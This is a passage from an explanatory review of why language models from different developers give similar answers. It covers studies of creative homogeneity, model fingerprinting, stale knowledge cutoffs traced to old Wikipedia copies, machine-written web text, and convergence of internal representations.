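People might choose the river nearly as often. It is among the oldest metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace it to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but did not use them because they suspected chatbots had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people by giving three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different developer. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an ordinary object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start with a word and give a chain of up to 20 associations. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

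The table shows the average distance between two respondents' answers, measured as 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings. A higher number means more variety.

| Test | Seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Alternative Uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were more alike than the people's on every test, although individually they were about as original. Some people may have secretly used chatbots, but that would have made the people's answers more alike and the gap smaller. *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), the version Wenger and Kenett later published in a journal, reaches the same conclusion.

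When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, to remove differences in phrasing and length, the gap on the Alternative Uses Test shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. By these figures, phrasing could account for up to half of the gap on that test, although they consider its effect small. On the other two tests, all answers are lists of single words, so phrasing matters much less.

Instructions made some difference too. The models' average distance rose from 0.459 to 0.576 when Wenger and Kenett asked for bold, original answers and promised $200 for the highest score. It also rose slightly, to 0.492, when they asked for "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" answers. Any departure from the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant may push models away from their usual answers.

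If shared training data caused the similarity, models from the same company might be more alike than models from different companies, since they probably share more data. Wenger and Kenett compared five of Meta's Llama models with the seven unrelated models and found almost the same average distance, 0.441 against 0.445. The comparison was far too small to detect a modest difference, so it is weak evidence either way.

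### Thirteen languages

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison beyond English. They took 390 requests in 13 languages from a public collection in which about three volunteers had answered each request. They had 23 open models from five families answer each one 50 times.

Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different volunteers. The models' answers were more alike than the volunteers' in 12 of the languages. The exception was Basque, where the volunteers' answers were more alike.

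The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues checked this by cutting every answer to 500 characters, and by comparing short strings of letters instead of embeddings. The gap remained in both checks, but these covered only repeated answers from the same model. Length may therefore explain part of the similarity between different models.

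The Basque exception is poor evidence that the amount of web text in a language affects how varied a model's answers are. Davey and colleagues found that a model's answers in a language varied less, relative to people's, when the model was better at translating into that language. Once they allowed for translation ability, the amount of text available, which they estimated from the size of each language's Wikipedia, did not reliably predict the difference in variety between models and people. They also found that some of the smallest models wrote incoherently in Basque, which makes answers look varied. The requests differed from language to language, and the Basque volunteers may have written alike.

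### Telling the models apart

Language models differ enough that a classifier can usually tell which one wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). It correctly identified the source of new answers 97.1 per cent of the time. For four base models, which continued passages of web text from FineWeb, accuracy was 87.3 per cent.

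To find out what gave the models away, Sun and colleagues removed different kinds of information and trained a new classifier each time.

| What the classifier saw | Five chatbots | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% | 44.7% |
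| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Much of the difference is in vocabulary, since the classifier did well even with the words out of order. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", and Claude often used "based on" and "according to". Formatting alone identified the chatbots fairly well but was little help with the base models, which mostly wrote plain text.

Models can share ideas and still be easy to tell apart by style. For example, two models might always compare time to a river, but one opens 90 per cent of its answers with "Certainly" and the other only 10 per cent. A classifier using only the first word would identify the right model 90 per cent of the time. Real classifiers can combine hundreds of small differences like this.

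The classifier still beat guessing by a wide margin on the summaries, so the models do differ somewhat in substance. Part of the difference is how much each model includes. Sun and colleagues describe GPT-4o's answers as detailed and Claude's as restricted to the main points. Many of their requests were less open-ended than a request for a metaphor, so their test provides little evidence about which ideas a model picks when it is free to choose.

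Davey and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. These averages fit both findings, since each model has its own style but models still resemble one another more than people do. A user who wants a fresh idea gains something by trying a second chatbot, but probably gains more by asking another person.

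Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of post-training by training two companies' base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. A classifier could then tell the models apart only 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.5 per cent before, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier told the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time, even though they had the same pretraining corpus. Models that share a corpus can therefore still write differently after post-training, which can also make models with different corpora write alike.

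Chatbots may have picked up some of their habits from text that ChatGPT wrote, including pages on the web. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, without using any of Grok-2's answers. When they then gave it Grok-2's answers, it attributed 82.8 per cent to GPT-4o. But the classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, so it may have chosen GPT-4o because that model's answers were the closest to average.

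### Why the archive remains only a suspect

Some researchers suspect that shared training data makes models alike. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger says she expected the models to be similar because companies had trained them all on "the entirety of the internet". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on whether models' legal judgments match people's, suggests that overlapping collections derived from Common Crawl probably make models more alike. Neither source tests this explanation. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, post-training and text from other models among the possible causes, and leave the question to later research.

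None of these studies varied the pretraining data. Nearly all compared finished models, which differ in data, size and post-training at once. Sun and colleagues ran controlled experiments, but they changed only the post-training data. Without models that differ only in their pretraining data, nobody can say how much of the similarity begins in pretraining and how much comes later.

Even if the similarity begins in pretraining, the shared archive may not be the cause. Like the canal's wrong date, the river metaphor is on so many pages that separate crawls would all have collected it. If models from rival companies shared a metaphor found on only a handful of pages, that would be better evidence of a common archive.

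## Tracing dates, errors and machine-written text to the archive

Researchers can trace some text from web pages into models because it is datable or odd. The most convincing evidence comes from old versions of Wikipedia articles, which explain why some models' information is older than their stated cutoffs suggest. Researchers have also traced a nonsense phrase from a misread journal to models from two companies, but they only infer that it passed through the archive. Chatbot-written text is now common in the archive, though there is little direct evidence of how it affects the models trained on it.

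### Finding the version a model knows best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted the opening of each version. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after the tokens before it. If a model gives every token a probability of one eighth, the perplexity is 8. A lower number means a better prediction.

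For each month, the researchers averaged the results over all the articles, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Suppose the article on the canal gave the date as 1832 until an editor corrected it in 2021. A model trained mostly on copies from 2019 would predict the old wording better, even if its corpus also contained the corrected article. A single article is weak evidence, but the results were nearly the same with 100 articles as with 5,000.

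The table shows what they found for models released between 2021 and early 2024, all of them now obsolete.

| Models | Newest snapshot in the corpus | Separate copy of Wikipedia | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 2020 | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| Falcon (version trained only on RefinedWeb) | February 2023 | None | About January 2020 |
| LLaMA | 2020 | August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
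| RedPajama | January 2023 | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| OLMo | June 2023 | March 2023 | Later than LLaMA and RedPajama |

RedPajama's training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood almost four years earlier.

### Old copies in new snapshots

To explain the lag, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text for near-copies of the articles and matched each copy to the month whose version it most resembled. In RedPajama's corpus, more than 80 per cent of the copies came from before 2023.

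New snapshots of the archive contain a lot of old text, partly because websites copy Wikipedia articles and may never update them. RefinedWeb's developers removed every page on Wikipedia's own site, but the Falcon model trained on their corpus still learned the articles from copies elsewhere.

The other reason is that software for removing duplicates misses many of these copies. C4 kept two documents that differ only in their spacing, and other surviving pairs differ only in their citation numbers.

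The Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, mostly avoided the problem. It contained relatively little text from Common Crawl, and its developers repeated their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A second version of Pythia was trained on the same corpus after further deduplication removed the repeated copies, and its effective cutoff was earlier and less sharp. This comparison is close to a controlled experiment, and it suggests that the effective cutoff depends largely on the number of copies from each period. Developers can therefore reduce the lag by repeating recent copies or, as Dolma 3's developers did, by keeping only the latest of several near-identical pages.

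The lag mainly affects pages that people revise. Cheng and colleagues also tested models whose archive data ended in 2020 on *New York Times* articles, which seldom change after publication. Perplexity rose for articles from early 2020, when that data stopped.

These results give some support to the claim that models trained on the same snapshots are out of date by similar amounts. Different developers built LLaMA, RedPajama and OLMo, but all of them used C4 as part of their training data, and the models' effective cutoffs are skewed towards C4's date of April 2019. The cutoffs still differ, which is consistent with the other snapshots each developer added.

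Separate crawls would have removed only part of this lag. A developer who first crawled the web in 2023 would still have found the stale copies on other sites, but only the current version of Wikipedia itself. The archive's old snapshots also contain Wikipedia's own outdated pages. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much each source contributed, so the archive's share of the lag is unknown.

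### A shared drop in February 2023

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 35 models, the newest released in August 2025, with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average grade fell abruptly.

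Several models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but does not reflect the first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a single drop in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff.

In Pęzik and colleagues' results, the first drop falls between 12 and 26 February 2023 for 12 models from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They do not explain this pattern, but shared snapshots could be the cause. RefinedWeb's data end in February 2023 and RedPajama's in January. If many developers relied on corpora from that time and added less text from later months, their models would contain less information about events after the same point.

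However, the models also answered the same questions. If those about events after mid-February 2023 happened to be harder, many models would do worse from that date whatever their training data. The drop appears in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma 3 27B, but not in the same companies' stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each company probably trained both of its models on much of the same web text, so a simpler explanation is that the later questions were harder and the weaker models got more of them wrong. That may not be the whole explanation, because Moonshot's Kimi K2, one of the largest models in the test, also has the drop.

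Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also all have a drop in the week of 3 September 2023, although their stated cutoffs range from December 2023 to July 2024. To test whether the questions or missing text caused the drop, researchers could replace the questions with a new set about the same months. The drop would probably move or disappear if the questions caused it, but should remain if text is missing.

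Stated cutoffs are even weaker evidence of a common archive. Companies need time to train and test a model, so those that release models at about the same time will often have stopped collecting data at about the same time, as Google and Meta did with Gemma 3 and Llama 4, which both have a stated cutoff of August 2024. The gap between cutoff and release was about four months for Claude Sonnet 4, six for Gemini 2.0 Flash and eight for Llama 4. A cutoff that falls close to a snapshot is also weak evidence, because the snapshots are monthly and almost any date is within a few weeks of one.

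### A phrase from two misread papers

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. Digitising the papers joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Images of the pages show the two words side by side, so this part of the history is well established.

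The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of an unrelated mistake. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

To find out which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced it, while two earlier models, GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. The researchers report that the error persists in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The stated cutoffs of these two models, October 2023 and April 2024, came before publicity about the phrase began in early 2025, so they did not learn it from that publicity.

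That is good evidence that models from two companies learned the same rare error, but not that they treat "vegetative electron microscopy" as a real technique. A model that completes a sentence from a 1950s paper may only have memorised the passage, and it might still answer correctly if a user asked what the phrase meant.

The evidence for the archive's role is less direct. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the "most likely vector". GPT-3 trained on the archive, unlike GPT-2 and BERT. But GPT-3 also had other new sources, including books, and was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Larger models memorise more rare text. The article does not identify an archived page containing the phrase, although the snapshots are public and anyone with enough computing power can search them.

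The link to Claude is weaker still, because Anthropic had not disclosed Claude 3.5's training data in detail. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* suggests shared use of Common Crawl could explain why both companies' models produce the phrase. This is plausible, since Anthropic apparently names the archive as a source for a later model. But the error is in the digitised papers, so if they are openly available online, two private crawlers could have collected it too.

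### How much of the archive is machine-written

Pew's figure of 35 per cent covers only dated pages from after ChatGPT's release. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the study's main report, puts the share at 10 per cent of all English pages sampled from the same July 2026 snapshot. Many of the other pages are older than ChatGPT.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported much higher figures in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and estimated that AI had written or edited text on about 24 per cent of pages in the August 2026 snapshot, and on 32.8 per cent of English-only pages.

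Both teams used the same free detector, made by the company Pangram. It gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and Pew counted every page that scored at least 0.2. Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the adjustment works as follows. If the detector flags a share q of all pages, catches a share s of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the true share is

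(q − f) / (s − f)

Pew's detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. In one test by Visokay and colleagues, the detector flagged 72 per cent of fully machine-written English texts. If both rates applied to Pew's sample, the corrected share of machine-written pages would be about 13 per cent (0.09/0.71).

So the adjustment explains little of the gap between 10 and 32.8 per cent. The teams also set the detector differently and studied different pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which were about 40 per cent of the pages. Without a direct comparison of the two methods, the true share for English pages is quite uncertain.

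The higher estimate also has weaknesses. To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues counted the pages the detector flagged in snapshots from before 2022. Pangram's newer commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from that period, which supports this approach. But the free detector wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of the pages that mixed English with another language, and it caught only 36 per cent of machine-written texts in other languages. The estimates for those pages therefore depend heavily on the corrections for these errors. The researchers added a second detector, Binoculars, for pages with English text, but their own model implies that it did little better than chance on web pages.

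*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports 35 per cent, using data from the Internet Archive, but this match gives Pew's figure less support than it appears to. Both studies relied on a Pangram detector, so they could share its mistakes. The paper's figure is also for websites newly published in mid-2025, whereas Pew's covers pages published from late 2022 to July 2026.

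All three studies still show a steep rise, and ordinary detector errors are unlikely to explain it. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the free one in 96 per cent of cases and showed the same upward trend.

Machine-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 27.5 per cent on the least connected domains and 11.6 per cent on the most connected. Separate crawlers would probably differ most in which obscure sites they visited, so they might collect different machine-written pages.

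### From the archive into a corpus

The share of machine-written text is higher in the newest snapshot than in a corpus, because developers also add older snapshots that contain almost none. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply a share of about 11 per cent in January 2025. Dolma 3's snapshots end in December 2024 and go back years, so their average share should be well below 11 per cent.

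Filtering could raise or lower the share of machine-written pages. Suppose 24 per cent of the raw pages are machine-written. If a filter is twice as likely to keep these pages as others, their share rises to 39 per cent. If it is half as likely, their share falls to 14 per cent. DCLM's classifier favours text that resembles sample answers for assistants, so it may well favour pages that assistants wrote. None of these three studies measured the share after filtering.

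Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web was becoming more uniform. In months with more AI text, pages were more alike in meaning. They found no significant loss of variety in style, which they measured by comparing the three-character strings in different pages. The correlation between AI text and similarity of style was 0.24. With only 33 months of data, it had to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result for meaning is also uncertain, because anything else that changed steadily over the same months could produce a similar correlation.

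### How a page could pass on a chatbot's habits

Suppose a travel site publishes ChatGPT's description of the canal and the page ends up in another company's training corpus. That company's base model then learns to predict ChatGPT's phrasing along with the rest of the corpus. The more such pages the corpus contains, the more likely the model is to write like ChatGPT when the request doesn't call for another style. Post-training may then strengthen or replace this tendency.

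Some of these habits have become more common on the web. In pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in 2026. Sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4 over the same period. Visokay and colleagues expect this to make later models write more like earlier ones, but they did not test any.

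Chatbots' descriptions of themselves could spread in the same way. People sometimes publish a chatbot's output without removing lines such as "I am an AI language model". Snoswell and colleagues note that this phrase has appeared in papers that journals later retracted. If many pages contain an assistant's answers along with OpenAI's name or a particular cutoff date, a model trained on them may give those details as its own unless post-training teaches it otherwise.

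Pęzik and colleagues' results contain a possible sign of this. They asked each model for its cutoff, and Grok-3, Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral's Ministral 8B all answered October 2023, which is the cutoff OpenAI states for GPT-4o. The answers had little to do with what the models knew, since their last measured drops ranged from January 2023 to December 2024. But some matches could be chance, because they tested 35 models and there are only a few dozen plausible months. People have also written about GPT-4o's cutoff, so a model could have learned the date from a human author.

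The evidence from style is also ambiguous. Sun and colleagues found a resemblance between Grok-2 and GPT-4o. It could have come from ChatGPT's text on the web, but deliberate training on OpenAI's answers would leave much the same traces.

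## Similarity in models' internal representations

Before answering a text, a language model converts it into long lists of numbers, which researchers can compare across models. Models from different companies represent texts in partly similar ways. This could be because they all learned about the same world, or because they learned from the same web pages. The evidence does not show which, and two models with similar representations can still disagree about facts, such as the date of a canal.

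### Comparing two models' neighbours

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and this list is the model's representation of that token in its context. Researchers often represent a whole text by the last token's list or by the average of all the tokens' lists. The sentence embeddings that Jiang and colleagues used to compare chatbots' answers are also representations.

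Researchers compare two models' internal representations by checking whether the same items are similar in both. They find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share that the two models have in common. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of this share across all items. Comparing the representations number by number would be meaningless, because one model may use a longer list of numbers for each item than another or hold the same information in a different order.

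Here is an invented example with six words and k = 2. Model B puts "lake" close to "cake", perhaps because of their spelling.

| Word | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| canal | river, lake | river, lake | 2 |
| river | canal, lake | canal, lake | 2 |
| lake | river, canal | cake, river | 1 |
| bread | cake, oven | oven, cake | 2 |
| cake | bread, oven | lake, bread | 1 |
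| oven | bread, cake | bread, cake | 2 |

The models share 10 of 12 neighbours, a score of 0.83, but with so few words even unrelated models would often agree. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the expected score for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), with n items and k neighbours per item. That is 0.40 here, but about 0.01 with 1,024 items and ten neighbours per item.

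Other measures use the similarities between all pairs of items. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if the two models' similarities match apart from overall scale.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when their designs, training data and purposes differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, text and pictures are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either will come to represent the world behind them.

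Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by how well they did on a range of visual tasks, then measured how similar the models' internal representations were within each group. The best models had similar representations, while those of the weak models varied more.

Huh and colleagues then compared how vision models represent pictures from Wikipedia with how language models represent the pictures' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16, so an average item had 1.6 of its ten neighbours in common. That is about 16 times the score expected by chance, but far below the maximum of 1. They leave open whether it indicates strong or weak similarity.

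"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks than for a model that does one. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, so large models should not develop needlessly complicated ones of their own.

To show how the same world could lead to the same representation, Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised type of model that learns which things occur together. The similarity that it assigns to two things, a and b, approaches their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

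log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If "canal" and "barge" each appear in 1 per cent of passages, they would appear together in 0.01 per cent by chance. If they appear together in 0.2 per cent, that is 20 times as often as chance, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3.0. If every event in the world had exactly one counterpart in text and one in pictures, the frequencies would be the same in both, so a text model and a vision model would learn the same similarities.

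Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the similarity between language and vision models, as their account predicts.

The formula also applies to text that is wrong. If hundreds of sites wrongly date the canal to 1832, "canal" and "1832" will often occur together, and models trained on those sites will learn the connection. Models can therefore converge on the statistics of the web without converging on the truth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, accepting that embeddings align but rejecting an underlying reality as the explanation.

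### The same world or the same web

The alternative explanation is that the models trained on much of the same data. LLaMA and BLOOM, two of the language model families compared, trained partly on filtered versions of Common Crawl. The captions in the test came from Wikipedia, which is in most pretraining corpora. The vision models that best matched the language models were versions of CLIP, which trained on images paired with text.

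Vision models trained only on pictures also matched the language models to some extent, so shared captions cannot explain all of the similarity. But pictures on the web reflect people's choices too. If people mostly photograph canals with barges on them, and usually mention barges when they write about canals, models could learn the same connection from pictures and from text.

Both explanations imply that models trained on different documents from one web should learn nearly the same representation of anything common. In Huh and colleagues' formula, a representation depends on how often things occur together, whichever documents they occur in, and two large random samples of one web contain common phrases about equally often. The models would differ mainly on rare material, such as a dialect missing from one sample.

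| Training data of the two models | If the shared world is the cause | If shared web text is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random samples of one web | Similar | Similar |
| Web pages and an unrelated library on the same subjects | Similar, if both are detailed enough | Less similar |
| Text in different languages | Similar where the texts describe the same things | Less similar |
| Web text and a robot's sensor readings | Similar in whatever both record | Little similarity |

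Comparing models trained on different languages may not show whether their representations are similar because they share training data or because they model the same world. English text may connect wedding dresses with white and Chinese text may connect them with red, and both can be accurate, so a difference between an English and a Chinese model would be compatible with either explanation. Non-web data would be a better test, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions, such as those a robot might use.

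### Similarity that comes from the measurement

Some of the reported convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger and colleagues identify two measurement problems that each make larger models look more alike.

A model's width and depth can both inflate similarity scores. Width is the length of the list of numbers a model uses to represent each input. When these lists are long compared with the number of inputs in the test, centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives a positive score even to random numbers. Depth, the number of layers, matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. With 32 layers in one model and 24 in the other, there are 768 chances to find a good match by luck.

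To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole calculation many times. They find the score τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. If the real score s is higher than τ, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is zero. If s is 0.70 and τ is 0.60, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.25.

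Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, linear CKA before calibration rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The mutual nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Better models' representations therefore seem to match more closely in which items are close together, but not in how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast is hard to interpret because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

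Calibration compares the similarity between two models' representations with what would be expected if the representations were unrelated. Two models that had memorised the same captions would pass this test as easily as two that had learned about the world separately, so calibration does not help to decide whether the similarity comes from the shared world or the shared web.

The models' design could also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, whose weights are random, and only 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to the transformer design, since untrained models have learned nothing from text. Some of the 0.864 could also be the kind of artefact Gröger and colleagues describe.

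### Comparisons between language models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate one text embedding model's representations into another's. They trained the translator on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other, so it never saw the same passage in both forms. The training rewarded translations that a second program could not tell from genuine embeddings, that kept the distances between passages, and that returned to the original when translated back.

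The translation worked well on ordinary text. For example, GTR and Granite, two embedding models with different base designs, produced embeddings of the same passage with a cosine similarity of about zero before translation and 0.81 afterwards. The translated embedding was closest to the right passage, out of 8,192, 99 per cent of the time. Across all 20 combinations of five text models, this accuracy ranged from 82 to 100 per cent. It was lower for medical records, at 1 to 60 per cent for models with different base designs, and 0 to 72 per cent for translations to or from CLIP. Guessing would give about 0.01 per cent.

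Such translation would be impossible if each model arranged texts in its own arbitrary way. However, Jha and colleagues used separate passages only to train the translator. They did not control what the embedding models had learned from, so those models could have trained on many of the same pages. One of them, GTE, is built on BERT, which Google did not pretrain on Common Crawl. This suggests that two models need not share the archive during pretraining for such translation to work, but GTE's developers trained it further to produce embeddings, and that later text could have come from the web.

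Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 language models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, at every layer, found each text's ten nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar activations. In every pair of models, layers at about the same relative depth shared more of these neighbours than other layers did.

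One example is an article about ice climbing. At layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each roughly a third to a half of the way through the model, seven of the article's ten neighbours were the same. An average of about 0.05 neighbours would match by chance. At layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma, six were the same, but none of the article's ten neighbours at Llama's layer 30 had been among its ten at layer 10.

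The texts that the earlier layers grouped together had little to do with climbing, and many ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter. Web pages often contain such lines, so a model could have learned to recognise them from a shared archive, but any other large crawl would have contained them too. Wolfram and Schein found no such common feature in the texts that the later layers grouped together, and they did not test what caused the agreement in either set of layers.

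They also gave English book passages to one model and German translations of the same passages to another. Matching layers still agreed more than other layers did, but only weakly. Many of these models had trained on several languages, so the result does not show how well a model trained only on English would agree with one trained only on German.

Models also resemble one another in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. At each layer, a table of weights records how much each token draws on the others. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) averaged these tables over all the layers and called the result first-order attention. For second-order attention, they multiplied the tables from pairs of layers to follow information through two steps, and averaged the results. Third-order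 attention follows information through three steps.

Researchers trained an image classifier to recognise which text had produced a given attention pattern in some models, then tested it on patterns from a model it had not seen. After training only on patterns from Llama and Gemma models, it picked the right text for Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B 52.6 per cent of the time from first-order attention and 76.5 per cent from third-order. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for some other models. Another program could also work out the grammatical links between words from the patterns.

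Liang and colleagues suggest that similar training objectives and attention mechanisms cause the similarity in internal representations, but they did not vary the training data. English grammar is the same in novels, court records and web pages, so models trained on separate English libraries would probably show much of the same similarity.

### What happens when the text changes

A controlled experiment with small models comes closer to testing the effect of the text itself. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of the same design, each with 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and others learned English and one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German. The two models in each comparison were trained on either the same English text or separate sets of English documents.

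The researchers used 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's representations into line with the other's. Rotation doesn't change the distances within a model. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as white against red or individualism against collectivism. They subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting values, so zero means no more disagreement than a different random start would cause.

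| Median disagreement beyond random variation | Same English documents | Separate English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount of English training | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Same total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

In all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions), the bilingual and English-only models' representations of English concepts differed by more than random variation. Training on a second language therefore seems to change how a model represents English. Part of the difference could come from the amount of training, though. A bilingual model trained on as much English as the English-only model has also trained for twice as long, and one trained for the same time has had half as much English.

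Training models on separate English documents made no consistent difference to how similar their representations were, as the frequency argument predicts. If two samples of English from one source give much the same representations, developers who each crawled the web separately would probably have built models with similar representations of common concepts even without a shared archive.

This inference is tentative because the models are tiny by current standards and were trained on at most about 100 million tokens. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model for each bilingual condition and wrote the 50 contrasts themselves. The effect also depends on the measure. Disagreement about each concept's 25 nearest neighbours exceeded the random variation by only 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016. As in Gröger and colleagues' results, neighbours were more stable than exact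 positions.

Web text may well be one cause of the similarity between large models, since training data affects a model's representations. But none of these studies compared models trained on web pages with otherwise identical models trained on an unrelated collection about the same subjects, so the size of the effect is unknown. The case against the archive itself as a separate cause is somewhat stronger, at least for common concepts, because models do not seem to need the same documents to represent them similarly.

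### Similar representations without the same facts

Two models could both represent a canal as similar to rivers and barges, while one dates it to 1832 and the other to 1836. One wrong digit would barely change a similarity score averaged over thousands of texts. Two models with quite different representations could also both have memorised 1832. Similar representations are therefore poor evidence that models make the same mistakes when they answer questions.

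*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev et al., 2026) shows how far the two can diverge, even inside a single model. The researchers trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that every token had a different number in each copy, so the copies functioned as two languages with no words in common. They added invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and some facts appeared more often in one copy than in the other.

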